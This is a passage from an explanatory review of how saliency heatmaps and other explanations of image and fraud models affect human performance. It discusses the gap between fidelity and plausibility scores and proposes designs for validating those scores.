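The heatmap that ignores the network comes from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture. It worked about as well as Grad-CAM, which suggests that people gained little from Grad-CAM's connection to the network. The two also performed similarly when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. In this analysis, people who saw any of the three heatmaps beat an automatic confidence threshold by 6 to 8 points on everyday photographs, compared with 4 points for people who saw no heatmap.

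The researchers also correlated people's accuracy on each image with three automatic scores for its heatmap. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. This is weak evidence about fidelity for three reasons:

- All three scores measure how well the heatmap overlaps a box that people drew around the object, so they measure plausibility.
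- Only about two people judged each combination of image and aid, which makes the accuracy figures noisy. If their reliability were 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22.
- The calculation used only images that the network had labelled correctly. It can show whether a heatmap persuades people to accept a right answer, but not whether it helps them catch a wrong one.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe a larger study, with 1,150 participants, and also question whether the usual automatic scores reflect usefulness. They tested attribution methods in three realistic scenarios and found that how much each method helped people understand the model varied widely from one scenario to another. A single published ranking of explainers therefore can't predict which will help in a new scenario. Fidelity scores measured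 separately in each scenario might do better, since fidelity also depends on the model and the data.

Experiments that directly vary fidelity avoid the problems of correlating scores. When Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps, people were clearly worse at predicting the AI's output. But in the second fraud study, replacing real explanations with random features made no clear difference to the analysts' decisions.

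These results are compatible because predicting an AI requires knowing what information it uses, while judging an order requires knowing about the order itself. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. If so, even a perfect explanation would have given the analysts little new information. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. A network can base its answer on the bird in an image and still name the wrong species, and a faithful heatmap won't reveal the mistake. People can spot it by comparing the bird with photographs of the species the network named, if the feathers are a different colour.

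A weak correlation between fidelity scores and human performance could therefore mean that fidelity doesn't help with the task, or that the scores don't measure fidelity. The second possibility is a real concern, given that some scores rank random heatmaps above real explanations. An evaluator can separate the two by using a model whose right explanation is known. They make accurate and deliberately degraded explanations, score both, and give them to people doing the real task:

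| | People do better with accurate explanations | People do equally well with both |
|---|---|---|
| Score is higher for accurate explanations | the score is a useful guide for this task | fidelity makes no difference to this task |
| Score is no higher for accurate explanations | the score is invalid | the score is invalid, and fidelity makes no difference to this task |

The fraud study belongs in the right-hand column because it compared real and random explanations without a fidelity score. However, nobody checked how accurately the three explainers described the retailer's model. If they described it badly, the random explanations may not have been much worse than the real ones.

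Lago and colleagues propose using automatic scores to decide which explanations of medical images are worth testing with doctors. An explanation must first pass tests of stability, plausibility and fidelity, in that order. Doctors then do the task with and without it, and it is useful if it helps them do better or finish faster. Screening for fidelity saves doctors' time, and it makes sense if they need to know what the network relies on. Screening for plausibility is riskier. Lago and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly shows a network using patient information in the background of an image. This heatmap would fail the plausibility test, so doctors would never see it, even though it could have warned them about the network.
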